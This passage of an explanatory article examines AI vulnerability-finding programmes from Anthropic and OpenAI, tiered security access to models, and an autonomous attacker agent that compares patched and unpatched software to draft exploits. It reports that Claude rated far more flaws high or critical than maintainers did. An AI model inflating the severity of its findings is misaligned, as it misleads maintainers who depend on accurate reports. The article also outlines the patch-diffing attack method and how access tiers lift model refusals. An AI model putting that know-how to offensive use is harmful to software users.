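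Validation also delays open-source fixes. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this route. Some of the others were duplicates or known flaws, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Sending unchecked reports gets them out sooner but leaves the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published so far, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine awaited assessment.

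Those results don't necessarily contradict the 94.2% accuracy on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed. That figure also counts real flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it doesn't mean that 94 of every 100 reports lead to a useful patch.

Maintainers also can't rely on the model's severity ratings to identify urgent reports. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, Cornelißen notes. This saves its maintainers work but also lets attackers read those reports.

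In August, Anthropic created a fund of $35 million in Claude credits. The fund supports patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack (TNW, 2026). Credits buy computing, so they help less with review, which still needs people. Designs that prevent flaws, as Rust's ownership rules do, could reduce the need for review.

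### Daybreak and access for verified defenders

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on writing patches. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* that the company released the full version of a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in June. The model refuses less security work than OpenAI's general models, and only verified defenders can use it, under extra monitoring. Part of the evidence for the model is its score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing flaws, where it scored 85.6% compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

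Daybreak also includes Codex Security, which scans code, checks the flaws it finds and proposes fixes for a person to review. By June, it had scanned 30,000 codebases, and OpenAI counted more than 500,000 findings as fixed. That number isn't comparable with Glasswing's 629, because Codex Security's users can often change the code themselves and a finding may be much less serious than a flaw that earns a CVE.

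Patch the Planet, OpenAI's open-source programme with Trail of Bits, had signed up more than 30 projects by late June, including curl, Go and Python. It pays researchers to help maintainers, which addresses the shortage of reviewers more directly than model credits do. The number of projects doesn't show how many fixes their maintainers have merged.

Anthropic restricts access in a similar way. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its general models block most security work, but that security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access:

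- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware and validating vulnerabilities.
- **Red Team Access** also allows authorised attacks on a system to test it.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions and is open to a small number of verified organisations.

In a 50-task test reported by The Hacker News, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. With Red Team Access, it blocked none and completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Red Team Access therefore gives approved users the model's full ability on these tasks, and its safety depends on Anthropic choosing those users well.

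Another approach is to give defenders a model's results without access to the model. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security now scans with Mythos 5 but gives customers only the findings and suggested fixes for code they own. A person must approve each fix.

These restrictions give defenders time, but perhaps not much. Four months after GPT-5.5-Cyber set its CyberGym record, Xiaomi reported a score of 94.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, although the two companies may have run the test differently. Anthropic expected many companies to soon have models as capable as its Mythos Preview.

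### How a published fix helps attackers

An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in a million-line program may have to search all of it. Once the maintainers publish a fix, the attacker can compare the old and new versions and focus on the lines that changed. If the new version checks a length that the old one ignored, the old one probably mishandles inputs that are too long. The developer's test for the fix may even contain an input that triggers the flaw. In an open-source project, the changed code and the test can both be public before the release that most users install.

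A fix protects people who install it and raises the risk for those who don't. If the fix is incomplete, it also shows attackers where to look for a way past it.

Attackers have now automated the comparison of patched and unpatched software. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes one that Google calls exploit_agent. It continuously compares versions of widely used software, infers from each new patch what was wrong, drafts an exploit and runs it against targets, with nobody directing the steps. It uses both leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own machines, so restrictions by AI developers could block only part of its activity.

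Google found the system on an exposed server that also held stolen data, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into, so the finding shows that the method is in use but not how well it works.

Many exploits derived from patches fail. After the maintainers of PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work. But an attacker can try each one and keep the ones that work, while a maintainer who accepted patches by trial and error would break the software.

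A simple model shows how the speed of attackers and the speed of users interact. Suppose that a fixed share of the remaining users installs a patch each day, so that half have installed it after m days, and that a working exploit appears E days after the release. The average time for which a user is exposed to that exploit is then:

exposed days = (m / ln 2) × 2^(−E/m)

| Half of users have installed after | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 1 day |
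|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 103 days | 129 days |
| 45 days | 41 days | 64 days |
| 7 days | 0.5 days | 9 days |

Faster exploits make only a moderate difference to slow users, who were exposed for months anyway, but they remove most of the protection that prompt users had. Even with an exploit after one day, though, cutting the halfway point from 90 days to seven reduces exposure by 93%. Writing the patch faster doesn't change the numbers in the table, which are measured from release, but it does give attackers less time to find the flaw independently before release.

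The top row may be close to normal. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's.

### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers never exploit most flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that over 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws.

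Although that share has stayed roughly the same, the number of exploited flaws has probably about doubled, because 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400 and the total number of flaws in 2025 was less than half of 100,000. Google's count of zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them and so before a patch could reveal them, has also risen. It averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August.

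The low rate also means a defender gains much more from repairing the right 1,400 flaws than 1,400 at random. A repair model can't choose them from the code alone, because the right choice also depends on how many people run the software and whether an attacker can reach it.

Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers have exploited two. An exploitation rate of 1.4% would give about six. VulnCheck sees the low count as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But the count would also be low if the flaws were too recent for attackers to have used yet, or if the fixes arrived in time, which was the purpose of the project.

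### Which side gains more

Defenders have three advantages. They can get the strongest models first, as Glasswing's partners did. They can scan private source code and repair flaws before releasing the program. And one repair can protect everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. Mozilla's 271 fixes are good evidence for the first and third advantages, since Mozilla had the model early and could send one update to all its users.

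Early access helps less when the person with the model can't make the repair. In November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known patch. Some are false alarms, but an attacker needs only one that is real and reachable. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can, and they don't have to preserve the program's functions or persuade a volunteer to review their work. According to Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, most attackers still use known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale. Slow installation of patches therefore matters more to them than any new kind of attack.

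Whether fixes arrive first probably depends on who controls the updates. A company that runs its own online service can find a flaw, repair it and install the fix on the same day, so a better repair model would help it directly. A small software library may have only one volunteer to review the patch, and the companies that use it may take months to upgrade. In that case, finding flaws faster can help attackers more than defenders until review and installation catch up.

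Anthropic plans to reduce the disclosure period for high and critical flaws to 30 days in January 2027, EconoTimes reports. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch such a flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covered only the 75 flaws, out of 530, that maintainers had patched. A shorter period would give maintainers a stronger reason to hurry and attackers less time to find the flaw themselves. But if a maintainer missed the deadline and Anthropic published anyway, attackers would learn of the flaw before users had a patch to install.
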